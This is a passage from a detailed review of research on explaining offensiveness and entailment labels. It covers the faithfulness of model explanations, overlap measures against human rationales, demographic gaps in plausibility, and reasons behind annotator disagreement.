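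"It insults young people as a group" supports labelling the invented comment offensive, and "It is ordinary teasing between generations" supports labelling it not offensive. Both describe the comment fairly, and neither contains a mistake that would discredit it, so the reader has very little to check. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) defines a reasonable label as one that somebody who would choose differently can still reach by reasoning they accept as valid. So if both labels are reasonable, acceptable reasoning exists for each, whichever the model chose and whatever made it do so.

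Some bad reasons look suspicious. *Explain the Flag* (2026), on a system that detects and explains hate speech, reports that explanations of misclassified texts tended to include extra material to justify the decision, and that some exaggerated how toxic a text was. But the researchers could tell which texts were misclassified because they already had labels to compare with the system's. When competent people disagree about a comment, A might find the extra detail perceptive while D finds it overblown.

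Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, test whether a model stands by its reasons instead of judging those reasons against people's opinions. They asked four models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, whether texts from five datasets were toxic and why. They then asked each model whether its list of reasons was enough, and followed up on individual reasons. The largest model, Llama 3.3-70B, stood by its complete list for more than 90% of the texts. Llama 3.1-8B answered that its list was enough for 40% to 60% of them, but added more reasons at least 80% of the time.

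All four models did poorly on individual reasons. Mothilal and colleagues expect every reason for calling a text toxic to be sufficient alone, and on their scale from 0 to 1 the largest model averaged about 0.1. That expectation is debatable, because an annotator might think, without being inconsistent, that "Your generation" and the accusation of greed are each harmless but offensive together. The failure to stand by a complete list is harder to excuse. But even if a model defended the same reasons every time, they might not have influenced its label.

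### Emotion, morality and disagreement

*Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan et al., 2024) tested whether examples of reasoning change how models label emotions and moral concerns. The researchers prompted models with example texts, their labels, and reasons that experts had written for those labels. They also made scrambled prompts, in which the texts, labels and reasons were unrelated. A model's predictions from a scrambled prompt show its prior, meaning the labels it tends to predict whatever the examples contain.

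With the proper examples, the larger models' predictions were closer to their own predictions from scrambled prompts than to the human labels. The researchers still judged 99% of GPT-4o mini's reasoning on morality reasonable with proper examples and 81% with scrambled ones. On emotion, the figures were 95% and 89%. Readers could therefore tell little from the quality of the reasoning about whether the model had used the examples. However, with scrambled examples, the moral labels followed from the model's reasoning only 48% of the time, which an attentive reader could have noticed. The test used only 100 texts per task, and models have changed a great deal since.

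Reasoning can also affect how well a model anticipates disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to estimate the share of annotators who would choose a label. If a model predicted 0.9 for the invented comment, where the true share is 0.6, its error would be 0.3. They compared ordinary models answering directly, the same models reasoning step by step, and reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, whose training rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. These are the average errors on examples that divided annotators sharply, when the prompt contained no worked examples:

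| Task | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Preferred chatbot reply | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

An ordinary model reasoning step by step had the smallest error on every task. The reasoning models did worse, but usually better than direct answers, so these figures are not evidence that reasoning itself does harm. On randomly chosen examples, where annotators mostly agreed, the results were mixed.

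Ni and colleagues looked at 40 cases in which a reasoning model and an ordinary one made different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model considered people with different backgrounds. All the prompts had included instructions to consider both the guidelines and people's backgrounds. A model that reasons in the first way might justify "offensive" by quoting the guidelines, without mentioning that D and E could read them differently.

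Reasoning does not reliably make a model revise its first impression. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that explicit deliberation makes moral verdicts only slightly more stable. In *CLASH* (2025), which uses high-stakes dilemmas, unsuccessful reasoning often involved settling on a judgement early or keeping an earlier perspective after the question had switched to a different perspective.

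### Three checks for reasons about persuasion

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tests for a task on which several reasons may be equally valid. Models saw an image and a message, such as "Make coffee at home", and decided whether the image was persuasive. They often took shortcuts, as when one model called an image persuasive because it showed a coffee machine, although human annotators had found it unpersuasive. Asking for a reason before the decision lowered accuracy in three of four models, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

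The researchers check each reason in three ways:

- *Groundedness*: does the image support what the reason claims about it? A language model judges this.
- *Consistency*: does the model's decision follow from the reason? A language model judges this too.
- *Sensitivity*: does the model's confidence fall when an image editor weakens the evidence that the reason cites?

For sensitivity, they calculate:

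Δ = log P(ŷ | I, m) − log P(ŷ | I′, m)

Here ŷ is the model's original decision, m is the message, I is the image and I′ is the edited image. The reason passes if Δ is above zero. None of the three checks uses the human label, so they could apply even if no label were correct.

Lee and colleagues compared models without extra training, models rewarded only for correct decisions, and models trained on reasons that larger models had written. The last group gave the most consistent reasons and the most grounded ones (79.3%, against 67.6% for the rewarded models and 61.5% for those without extra training). But the models without extra training, which were usually the least accurate, had the highest sensitivity, meaning they depended most on the evidence they cited.

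This may be partly due to how the training reasons were produced. The larger models received the correct label and wrote a reason to fit it. Training on such examples teaches a model to match reasons to decisions, which is bound to help with consistency, but it does not directly train the model to base its decision on the evidence in the reason.

Sensitivity is the only one of the three checks that concerns what influenced the decision, and it is the least certain. Any drop in confidence counts, however small, and human checkers thought that only 74.9% of the edits had shifted the image's persuasiveness as intended. The groundedness judge agreed only moderately with people. The researchers also kept only images on which at least 75% of the annotators' votes agreed, so the checks were not tested on sharply contested images.

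### People misreport their reasons too

People can't reliably give faithful reasons for their judgements, so it may seem unfair to demand them from models. The classic source for this objection is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its experiments, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They favoured the rightmost pair, but none gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people are asked why they did something, they often work out a plausible cause instead of observing the real one.

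Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, expected language models to pick up people's habits of explanation from human writing. Three raters looked at GPT-4's answers to 200 requests, and a majority of the raters found explanations in 137 of the answers. Many of these explanations were selective in the way people's are, but only one openly included subjective or biased criteria. Only 29 of the 200 requests asked GPT-4 to classify a text, so these findings may not hold for judgements of offensiveness. The raters also couldn't see criteria that the explanations left out.

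The objection is right that a human reason is not automatically a true account of what caused a judgement. A may be mistaken in saying that "Your generation" made the comment offensive. But this is a reason to doubt A's account as well as the model's, and it does not make the model's more faithful. It may also help explain why unfaithful reasons from models are so convincing, since a model that has learned from people's explanations can give the same plausible causes that people would.

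Models are also easier to check than people. Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each version of a question, and the model gave each one with no memory of the others. If a tester showed A the comment with "Some people" in place of "Your generation", A would remember the original when answering.

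## Human rationales as a standard, and whose rationales they are

Researchers who test an explanation's plausibility by comparing it with the words annotators marked treat these human rationales as the correct answer. On a subjective task, annotators often mark different words, so the score depends on whose rationales the researchers use and how they combine them.

### Measuring the match

Most later studies take their measures from *ERASER*. The simplest is intersection over union (IoU), the number of words in both highlights divided by the number in either:

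IoU = |R̂ ∩ R| / |R̂ ∪ R|

Here R̂ is the set of words the explanation highlights and R is the set the annotator marked. Another measure, token-F1, combines precision (the share of the explanation's words that the annotator also marked) with recall (the share of the annotator's words that the explanation includes):

token-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an explanation of the invented comment highlights "Your generation". Annotator C marked those two words and two more, so the IoU with C is 2/4 = 0.5. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and token-F1 is 0.67. For a single comment, token-F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures rank explanations in the same order.

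IoU-F1 is a score for a whole dataset. *ERASER* counts an explanation as a match if its IoU with any of the human rationales exceeds 0.5, and calculates an F1 score from the matches. Other papers use the name for different measures, so IoU-F1 scores aren't comparable across them. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) reports the share of examples with an IoU of at least 0.5. "Your generation" has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with C's marks, so it would match them by this rule but not by *ERASER*'s. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) gives the name to plain IoU. Muscato and colleagues describe a threshold in their main text, but the formula in their appendix is for token-F1.

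These measures need a cut-off to turn an attribution's scores into a highlight, but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) depends only on how the scores rank the words. A common way to calculate it is to go down the ranking, note the precision at each word the annotator marked, and average those values. Suppose an attribution ranks the words of the invented comment in the order "Your", "generation", "free", "wants", "everything", "for". Its AUPRC is 1 against A's marks and 0.89 against C's.

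The AUPRC against B's marks is still 0.53, even though the ranking puts B's four words in the last four places, the worst possible result. Marking a larger share of the words raises AUPRC for any ranking. Random rankings would average 0.76 against B's marks and 0.53 against A's, so an AUPRC means little without a random baseline. *ERASER* gives such baselines for its datasets. On one set of common-sense questions, random scores had an AUPRC of 0.594, attention weights had 0.606, and the other two attribution methods did worse than random.

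### A ceiling below 1

When annotators mark different words, no explanation can match all of them. These are the IoU scores for some possible highlights of the invented comment:

| Words highlighted | With A | With B | With C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your generation" | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "wants everything for free" | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| "Your generation wants everything" | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.61 |
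| All six words | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The best possible average is 0.61, which only one choice of words reaches. (For token-F1, the maximum is 0.72.) An explanation that scores 0.50 has reached about four-fifths of the 0.61 maximum, though its score may look mediocre.

The winning highlight is exactly what C marked. It is also the majority rationale, since at least two of the three annotators marked each of its four words. C happened to mark words from both halves of the comment, which doesn't necessarily mean C understood it better than A or B.

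The table leaves out D and E, who marked nothing. If a tester included them and counted two empty sets of highlights as a perfect match, an explanation that highlighted nothing would average 0.40 across the five annotators, compared with 0.37 for the majority rationale.

*ERASER* measured how well people agreed on which text to mark as a rationale in six of its seven datasets. The average F1 ranged from 0.62, for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, to 0.87, for checking claims against sources. Some of these figures overstate agreement, because they compare each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks. Most of the tasks also have answers that people can check, so agreement is probably lower for offensiveness.

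### How HateXplain built its answer key

Much of the research on explaining hate speech classifiers uses the HateXplain dataset. For this dataset, Mathew and colleagues asked two or three people per post to highlight words that could justify the final label. These people had not always chosen that label, so some may have been defending a decision they disagreed with. In the invented example, D might have had to guess what A, B and C found offensive. Jakobsen and colleagues let annotators justify only labels they had chosen themselves, because people often make mistakes when they explain other people's choices.

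Mathew and colleagues then averaged the marks and converted them into weights that add up to 1 for each post. They gave every word in a "normal" post the same weight.

They also used these weights in training to teach classifiers to focus on the words people marked, with mixed effects on plausibility. For a small recurrent network, token-F1 rose from 0.369 to 0.506 with explanations taken from its attention weights. For BERT, a larger and more accurate language model, token-F1 fell from 0.497 to 0.411. The most accurate classifier in the study therefore did not produce the most plausible explanations.

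Explanations that find slurs may score better against the human marks. Mathew and colleagues found that the three most frequent content words in the rationales for hate speech, two of them slurs, appeared in 30% of all the hateful posts. An attribution method could score well on such posts and still be of little use on the invented comment, which contains no slur and might offend people through a stereotype.

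Some of the labels behind the marks may also be mistakes. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trained a classifier that disagreed with the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers experienced in hate speech detection reviewed those posts and considered 335 of the labels problematic. Some posts labelled "normal", for example, contained derogatory language about a group. The review covered only those 597 posts, so it doesn't give an error rate for the dataset. It also can't fully separate errors from differences in judgement, because the two researchers may draw the line between "offensive" and "hate speech" differently from the original annotators without being more correct.

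An answer key of this kind also fits only one label. *UNIREX* (2021) points out that human rationales support the label in the dataset, while an explanation should support the label the model predicted. If a classifier called the invented comment "not offensive", it would make no sense to compare its explanation with A's reasons for calling the comment offensive.

### Marks as truth or as a reader's opinion

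In *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, Sen, Samory and colleagues question treating human marks as the correct explanation. People interpret a text through their own experience, and researchers often drop the examples on which annotators disagree, although those may reveal the most about a contested concept. Sen and colleagues think an explanation's overlap with human marks can help someone decide whether to accept a spellchecker's correction, but that moderators can't learn much from it about sexism or hate speech.

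They also object to how the measures count words. If an annotator marks "not", "too" and "bad" in "He's not too bad", the explanations "not bad" and "too bad" get the same score, even though "too bad" reverses the meaning. The measures also don't distinguish good human reasons from poor ones. In "women are terrible drivers", an annotator might mark only "terrible", which picks up the insult but misses the generalisation about women that makes the sentence sexist.

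Tan doubts that people can always explain labels they assign correctly. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few could explain why in any detail. Similarly, people may know that slapping a stranger is wrong without being able to give the moral theory behind it. Even when people can explain a judgement, they leave out most of the steps. Tan advises studying what people include and omit before using their explanations to train or grade models.

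These objections make a convincing case against treating the marks as the true reasons for a label, and an even stronger case against treating them as the model's reasons. But the marks can still serve a more modest purpose. Sen and colleagues accept that overlap measures how convincing an explanation would be to another person, and suggest that rationales could also help developers find the ambiguous parts of a concept and estimate how predictable its labels are. Tan likewise thinks incomplete explanations can be very useful.

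Overlap is only an indirect measure even of how convincing an explanation is, because people can accept reasons they didn't give. In the entailment study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, annotators often endorsed reasons other people had written. B might find a highlight on "Your generation" sensible, even though its IoU with B's own marks would be 0.

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people to rate the explanation itself, but people disagree about that too. In *UNIREX*, annotators rated how well highlighted words fitted the model's prediction, and their agreement was low (Fleiss's kappa of 0.16). Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate explanations of 40 HateXplain posts from 1 to 5. The explanation of a sarcastic post about girls joining the Boy Scouts received plausibility ratings of 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The explanation of a post that openly insulted Muslims received four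 4s and a 3. These are only two posts, but they suggest that people find it harder to agree on an explanation when the offence is implied.

Agreement between model and human rationales also depends on the task, so no single score counts as plausible for every task. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) compared the words language models picked out as their own reasons with the words people marked. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for some English texts, but between 0.12 and 0.24 for evidence for claims.

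### Keeping annotators' disagreement

The classifiers that Muscato and colleagues trained on majority and fuller versions of the annotations also differed in plausibility. The researchers used HateXplain and a Portuguese dataset of about 7,000 Instagram comments on Brazilian politicians, which two experts had labelled as offensive or not. Krippendorff's alpha for the labels was 0.42 in English (Mathew and colleagues had reported 0.46) and 0.75 in Portuguese. For the marked words, it was 0.49 in English and 0.62 in Portuguese.

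Mathew and colleagues collected marks on a post only after most annotators had agreed that it was hateful or offensive. Posts that everybody considered normal, and those that divided people three ways, therefore count towards the label figure only, so we can't conclude that the English annotators agreed more about reasons than about labels.

The study compares several ways of representing the marks. For the invented comment, they would look like this:

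| Representation | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard (words that most annotators marked) | "Your generation wants everything" |
| Union (words that anyone marked) | All six words |
| Soft (share of annotators who marked each word) | 0.67 for each of the first four words, 0.33 for "for" and "free" |

The soft version contains the most information, but it doesn't record who marked what. The shares would be the same if one person had marked all six words, another the first four and a third none. In that case, nobody would have separated the generalisation about an age group from the accusation of greed the way A and B did.

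Muscato and colleagues conclude that both hard and soft measures generally favour softer representations. Their results for plausibility are less tidy. These are the scores for one of their two training methods, which teaches a classifier's attention weights to follow the human marks:

| Marks used in training | English IoU-F1 | English token-F1 | English AUPRC | Portuguese IoU-F1 | Portuguese token-F1 | Portuguese AUPRC |
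|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Randomly sampled words | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| Soft, with one loss function | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |
| Soft, with another | 0.372 | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.105 | 0.322 | 0.663 |

On the Portuguese comments, hard marks scored best on all three measures, including AUPRC, which Muscato and colleagues classify as a soft measure. On the English posts, soft marks scored best on token-F1 and AUPRC with one loss function but did badly with the other. The classifier trained on randomly sampled words had the highest IoU-F1. There is no obvious reason why training on random words would help a classifier match human reasons, so small differences in IoU-F1 probably mean very little.

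With the other training method, switching from hard to soft marks on the English posts raised IoU-F1 from 0.141 to 0.498 but lowered AUPRC from 0.745 to 0.435. Whether soft marks seem better or worse than hard ones therefore depends on which measure a researcher reports.

In one of the paper's examples, including every annotator's reasons made the explanation less like a typical annotator's. Three annotators marked words in a post attacking refugees and liberals. The classifier trained on hard marks highlighted the same six words as the first annotator, while the one trained on soft marks highlighted all nine words that anyone had marked. The nine words have an average IoU of 0.70 with the three annotators' marks, compared with 0.80 for the six. Muscato and colleagues nonetheless see the example as evidence that soft training captures diversity better.

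Muscato and colleagues also report an average IoU between annotators of 0.35 for the English posts and 0.67 for the Portuguese comments. (The paper prints the Portuguese dataset's name for both figures, but the order and the alphas suggest that the lower one is for English.) The classifier's IoU-F1 of 0.539 is higher than 0.35, but this doesn't show that it agrees with people better than they agree with each other, because IoU-F1 and average IoU are different measures. If ten explanations each have an IoU of 0.55, their IoU-F1 is 1, but if each has an IoU of 0.45, it is 0. Studies also tend to compare classifiers with combined marks, which are easier to match than an individual's. In the invented example, the majority rationale has an average IoU of 0.61 with the three annotators, while pairs of annotators average only 0.28.

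In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) train models to predict each annotator's label and explanation instead of pooling them across annotators, though only for textual entailment.

### Whose reasons the models matched

If people mark different words, a model's explanations may resemble some people's reasons more than others'. To look for this pattern, Jakobsen and colleagues (2023) recruited annotators in six groups, defined by two age ranges (under 36 and over 37) and three ethnic categories (Black, Latino and White). They kept 744 of the 929 who took part. Many of those they excluded had signed up as Latino but described themselves as White in the survey, a mismatch that is common and not necessarily an error.

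Each annotator labelled about ten examples and marked the words that supported the label they chose. The examples were customer reviews, film reviews and common-sense questions. One person from each group annotated each example, so the study can't compare disagreement between groups with disagreement within them.

The researchers compared reasons only where all six groups had chosen the same label. That left 209 of 480 customer reviews, 152 of 263 film reviews and 161 of 500 common-sense questions. This restriction makes the comparison fairer, since people who choose different labels will naturally mark different words. But it also removes the most subjective examples, and would have excluded the invented comment.

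Jakobsen and colleagues then trained 16 language models of the BERT generation and extracted explanations by two methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation. On average, the best-matched and worst-matched groups differed by 0.054 on token-F1 and 0.081 on IoU-F1, about a fifth and a third of the average scores of 0.29 and 0.24. On reviews, the explanations generally matched the rationales of older annotators better than those of younger annotators of the same ethnicity, except on film reviews, where they matched young White annotators better than older White annotators. Groups differed little on the common-sense questions.

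The researchers conclude that models align best with older and White annotators, and suggest that the language of the training data may favour some age groups. But their appendix points to the number of words each group marked as another possible cause. For each group, they highlighted the same share of a sentence in the model's explanations as that group had marked on average. If a person and a model each pick 30% of the words at random, token-F1 will average roughly 0.30, and if each picks 35%, roughly 0.35. Random overlap therefore gives higher scores to groups that mark more words.

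| Ethnicity | Customer reviews: older | Customer reviews: younger | Film reviews: older | Film reviews: younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 33.7% | 32.5% | 32.1% | 25.1% |
| Latino | 31.5% | 29.8% | 30.7% | 27.8% |
| White | 34.7% | 29.1% | 29.1% | 32.7% |

Older annotators marked a larger share of the words in every case except White annotators on film reviews, and the age pattern in the models' alignment has the same exception. On the common-sense questions, all six groups marked between 31.9% and 34.1% of the words. The number of words marked could therefore explain much of the age pattern, but perhaps not all of it, since these shares also include examples on which the groups chose different labels.

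By the same calculation, random highlighting would achieve a token-F1 close to the average of 0.29. The average IoU-F1 is more impressive, because two random highlights of this size would rarely overlap by half in a long sentence.

Other results from the study don't depend on the age pattern. Larger models predicted labels better, but in most comparisons their explanations were less like people's, and the gaps between groups were no smaller. A model that matched a group's labels well didn't necessarily match the group's reasons, so equal accuracy for two groups doesn't show that the model's reasoning is equally similar to both groups' reasoning.

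Current models may not favour the same groups. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares language models' content moderation labels with those of different demographic groups. On one dataset, the groups whose labels were closest to the model's varied from one model to another. The study covers labels rather than reasons, but it is a reason not to treat the 2023 ranking as a fixed property of language models.

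### Posts about a group

Talukdar and colleagues also compare plausibility across groups, but they group posts by the people the posts are about. The invented comment would count as a post about young people, whoever had annotated it. A model's explanations could be equally plausible for posts about young and old people and still match older annotators' reasons much better than younger annotators'.

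The researchers used HateXplain posts about eight groups, including women, Jews, Arabs and refugees. They calculated the average AUPRC for each group and subtracted the lowest average from the highest. For BERT, this gap was 0.08 with Integrated Gradients and 0.07 with SHAP. For RoBERTa, a similar but stronger model, it was 0.06 and 0.05.

They then trained a version of RoBERTa with two additions. One taught it to predict which words people had marked. The other was an adversary, a small extra classifier that tried to identify the targeted group from RoBERTa's internal representation of the post, while training pushed RoBERTa to make this difficult. With both additions, the gap fell to 0.03 with Integrated Gradients and 0.02 with SHAP. A separate comparison shows how much each contributed:

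| Training | AUPRC, Integrated Gradients | Gap, Integrated Gradients | Gap, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.55 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| With human marks | 0.58 | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| With the adversary | 0.56 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| With both | 0.59 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

Training on human marks mainly made explanations more plausible, while the adversary mainly narrowed the gap. A model trained on human marks would be expected to match them better, but the improvement was about as large on test posts as on training posts, so the model had not just memorised the marks it was trained on.

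The size of the effect is uncertain for several reasons. The figures for individual groups don't always agree with the reported gaps. BERT's AUPRC with Integrated Gradients was 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees, a difference of 0.11, but the reported gap is 0.08. With SHAP, which the researchers ran on only 1,000 posts, the differences between groups were not statistically significant even before mitigation. Some gap between the highest and lowest of eight noisy averages would appear even if the explanations were equally plausible for every group. The training settings list only one random seed, and explanations can change a good deal with the seed.

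The paper's other measure, plain IoU, has an artificial limit because Talukdar and colleagues highlight every word whose score is at or above the median, which is at least half the post. If annotators marked a fifth of the words, even a perfect ranking could reach an IoU of only 0.4, so the best model's 0.34 is better than it looks.

### Whether equal plausibility is the right aim

Both studies treat a smaller gap as fairer. Jakobsen and colleagues base this on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that groups should fare equally unless equality would make the worst-off group worse off. They also expect a model that is correct for reasons only some groups accept to be less reliable for the other groups, although their experiment doesn't test that. Talukdar and colleagues focus on moderation, where people use explanations to decide borderline cases. If explanations are consistently less convincing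 for posts about refugees, moderators may handle those posts less well.

A gap is worth investigating, but closing it is not always an improvement. An explanation that highlighted nothing would be equally implausible for everyone, and Rawls's exception rules out that kind of equality. That did not happen in Talukdar and colleagues' experiment, where the averages rose for every group, for example from 0.47 to 0.60 for posts about refugees and from 0.58 to 0.63 for posts about women.

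The ceiling set by human agreement can also differ between groups. Suppose annotators' marks have an average IoU of 0.7 for posts about one group and 0.5 for posts about another, perhaps because insults to the second group are usually implied. A model that scores 0.56 and 0.40 has reached 80% of human agreement for both. Equalizing the raw scores would mean making explanations worse for the first group or expecting the model to exceed human agreement for the second. Talukdar and colleagues acknowledge that some low scores may reflect ambiguous annotation. Comparing raw AUPRC has a similar problem, because even random rankings score higher for a group whose posts contain a larger share of marked words.

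The most serious difficulty is that an accurate explanation may have to be more plausible to some people than to others. Suppose younger readers tend to share A's objection to "Your generation", older readers tend to share B's objection to the accusation of greed, and the classifier relies on "Your generation". A faithful attribution will seem more plausible to younger readers. This gap in plausibility is useful information about the classifier, and a developer could respond by retraining it to take the accusation into account. Adding "wants everything for free" to the highlight would also narrow the gap, but it would mislead older readers about how the classifier works.

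Talukdar and colleagues changed the model but not the attribution methods, so their smaller gap may reflect a real change in what the model relies on. They measured plausibility, not faithfulness, so confirming this would require a deletion test for each group. Without that test, a developer who rewards plausibility risks rewarding explanations that are persuasive but not faithful. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which proposes a rubric for grading explanations, notes that using plausibility as a mark of quality might encourage deception.

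Explanations can also affect their readers unequally. Content moderators' work already exposes them to psychological harm, and *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (2023) examines whether explanations of anti-Asian hate speech affect some moderators more than others. A highlight on a slur could match every moderator's marks equally well and still be more distressing for the moderators the slur insults.

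## Explaining the disagreement instead of the majority label

An explanation of the label "offensive" is of little use to annotators D and E, who reject the label, and it doesn't distinguish A's objection from B's. Some researchers therefore want models to predict the full distribution of judgements and explain it by giving the reasons behind each label. This is worthwhile only if people's reasons contain information that a count of their votes does not. The best evidence that they do comes from textual entailment, because few datasets on offensiveness record reasons in the annotators' own words.

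### The same label for different reasons

Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, asked 48 native English speakers to label 122 pairs of sentences and write a reason for each label they chose. At least ten people labelled each pair. Their dataset, LiveNLI, contains 1,415 reasons. "Ecologically valid" means that people explained their own labels, whereas in many other datasets they explained a label somebody else had supplied.

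In one pair, the speaker in the premise is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators chose contradiction. One assumed both sentences were about the same season, so the hypothesis named the wrong one. The other inferred that someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. A third annotator chose neutral because a person can get sick of both seasons.

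Jiang and colleagues found very different reasons for the same label in 16 of the 122 pairs, or about 13%. They counted two reasons as different if these were based on different parts of the sentences or on different assumptions. They had chosen 110 of the pairs because earlier annotators disagreed about them, so the share could be quite different in ordinary data.

In 28 pairs, annotators seem to have answered different questions. One hypothesis was that the commentator George Stephanopoulos has a very large following among pundits because of his position on air strikes. Some annotators judged whether he had a large following, and others judged whether his position on air strikes was the reason for it. Counting the labels would mix answers to the two questions.

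Annotators' reasons are also hard to guess. Two of the researchers had previously classified sentence pairs by inferring, from the text alone, why people might disagree about them. When one researcher later classified the pairs using annotators' written reasons, the two classifications agreed poorly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30). Changes to the categories may partly explain the low agreement.

### Eight kinds of reason

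*LiTEx* (2025) introduces a scheme for sorting written reasons about entailment into eight kinds. Six draw on the text:

- *coreference*, or whether two expressions refer to the same thing
- *syntax*
- *word meaning*
- *pragmatics*, or what the wording implies
- *absence of mention*, when the premise doesn't mention something in the hypothesis
- *logical conflict*

The other two draw on background knowledge of facts or of what usually follows from what. The scheme captures differences that highlights don't show, since people can mark the same words for different reasons, or different words for the same reason.

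The scheme was originally for people who agreed on a label. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, extended it to people who disagreed, using LiveNLI and VariErr NLI, the dataset whose annotators later reviewed their own reasons. They took four annotators from each dataset and measured how often they gave the same kind of reason, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| How the four labels split | Same kind of reason, VariErr NLI | Same kind of reason, LiveNLI |
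|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 2 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

In VariErr NLI, annotators who agreed on the label also tended to agree on the kind of reason. In LiveNLI there was almost no such link. Agreement on the kind of reason was 0.62 when annotators all chose the same label and 0.60 when they split evenly.

People can also reason alike and choose different labels. In one example, the hypothesis is that an author's hunches about managing an agency weren't realistic. One annotator chose neutral because the premise gives no information about whether they were realistic. Another chose contradiction because the premise doesn't state that they were unrealistic. Both noticed the same gap in the text, but the second annotator may have misapplied the labels, since missing information is normally grounds for neutral. When judging offensiveness,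 two people could agree that the comment generalises about the young but disagree about whether that is bad enough to count as offensive, without either being mistaken.

Hong and colleagues found that annotators who gave the same kind of reason were likely to choose the same label, but those who chose the same label often gave different kinds of reason. They conclude that most of the variation arises while people reason, before they settle on a label. The data don't fully support this conclusion, because some kinds of reason almost determine the label (somebody who writes that a fact isn't mentioned will usually choose neutral), and a written reason doesn't show that the annotator reasoned before choosing a label.

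### The same annotator, a caption and a photograph

Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, studied whether one person's label and reason change together. They used 225 sentence pairs whose premises were captions of photographs. Five annotators judged each hypothesis against the caption and later against the photograph, giving a label, a reason and a confidence score each time.

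Showing people a photograph, which could supply missing facts, did not clearly change how much they disagreed on average. Disagreement fell for 63 of the hypotheses and rose for 85. For example, when the premise was that a dog was playing with a football and the hypothesis was that the dog was happy, three people chose neutral and two chose entailment. All five kept their labels after seeing the picture.

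For 170 hypotheses, the amount or the make-up of the disagreement changed. The researchers compared the reasons given for these, which produced 850 pairs of judgements, each pair by one person:

| Label | Reason | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | 414 | 48.7% |
| Same | Similar | 234 | 27.5% |
| Same | Changed | 157 | 18.5% |
| Changed | Similar | 14 | 1.6% |

The remaining 31 reasons were too brief or generic to classify. Among people who kept their label and gave a clear reason both times, 40% changed their reason. One annotator twice judged a hypothesis about a girl to be false, first because the caption described her playing, not learning a new program, and then because her parents weren't in the photograph.

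These shares describe how individuals responded when the evidence changed, so they don't show how often two readers of the same text agree for different reasons. They also leave out hypotheses where the pattern of disagreement stayed the same. One researcher did all the classifying, although a second person checked 101 pairs and agreed on 89%.

### Predicting an annotator's label and reason

If annotators reason in characteristic ways, a model might learn to predict what each of them would decide and why. Hong and colleagues found that LiveNLI annotators differed markedly in their habits. One relied on inferences from background knowledge in 54% of reasons and another in 16%, although both judged the same sentences.

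Sarumi and colleagues built a system that takes a pair of sentences and the identity of an annotator, and produces that annotator's label and reason. It works in four steps:

1. A language model converts the sentences into a list of numbers, h.
2. The system looks up a second list for the annotator, u, which it has learned in training. It calculates a third, m, from the annotator's gender, age, nationality and education.
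3. It joins the three end to end, as z = [h; u; m], and a classifier uses z to predict which labels this annotator would choose.
4. A text generator writes the reason.

The researchers compared two versions of the last step. In the simpler one, the generator reads a prompt containing the sentences, a description of the annotator and the classifier's probabilities. In the other, a small network called a bridge turns z into extra input for the generator, so that the reason is based on the same internal numbers as the label. Both generators were trained to reproduce the reasons that the annotators had written.

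The data came from VariErr NLI, with 388 sentence pairs for training and 50 for testing. The bridge produced reasons somewhat closer in meaning to the annotators' own (53.4 against 51.0 on a scale up to 100). Sarumi and colleagues also report a large improvement in the labels. The F1 score was 70.5 for an earlier version of the classifier without explanations, 92.3 for the system with the simpler generator, and 93.9 for the system with the bridge.

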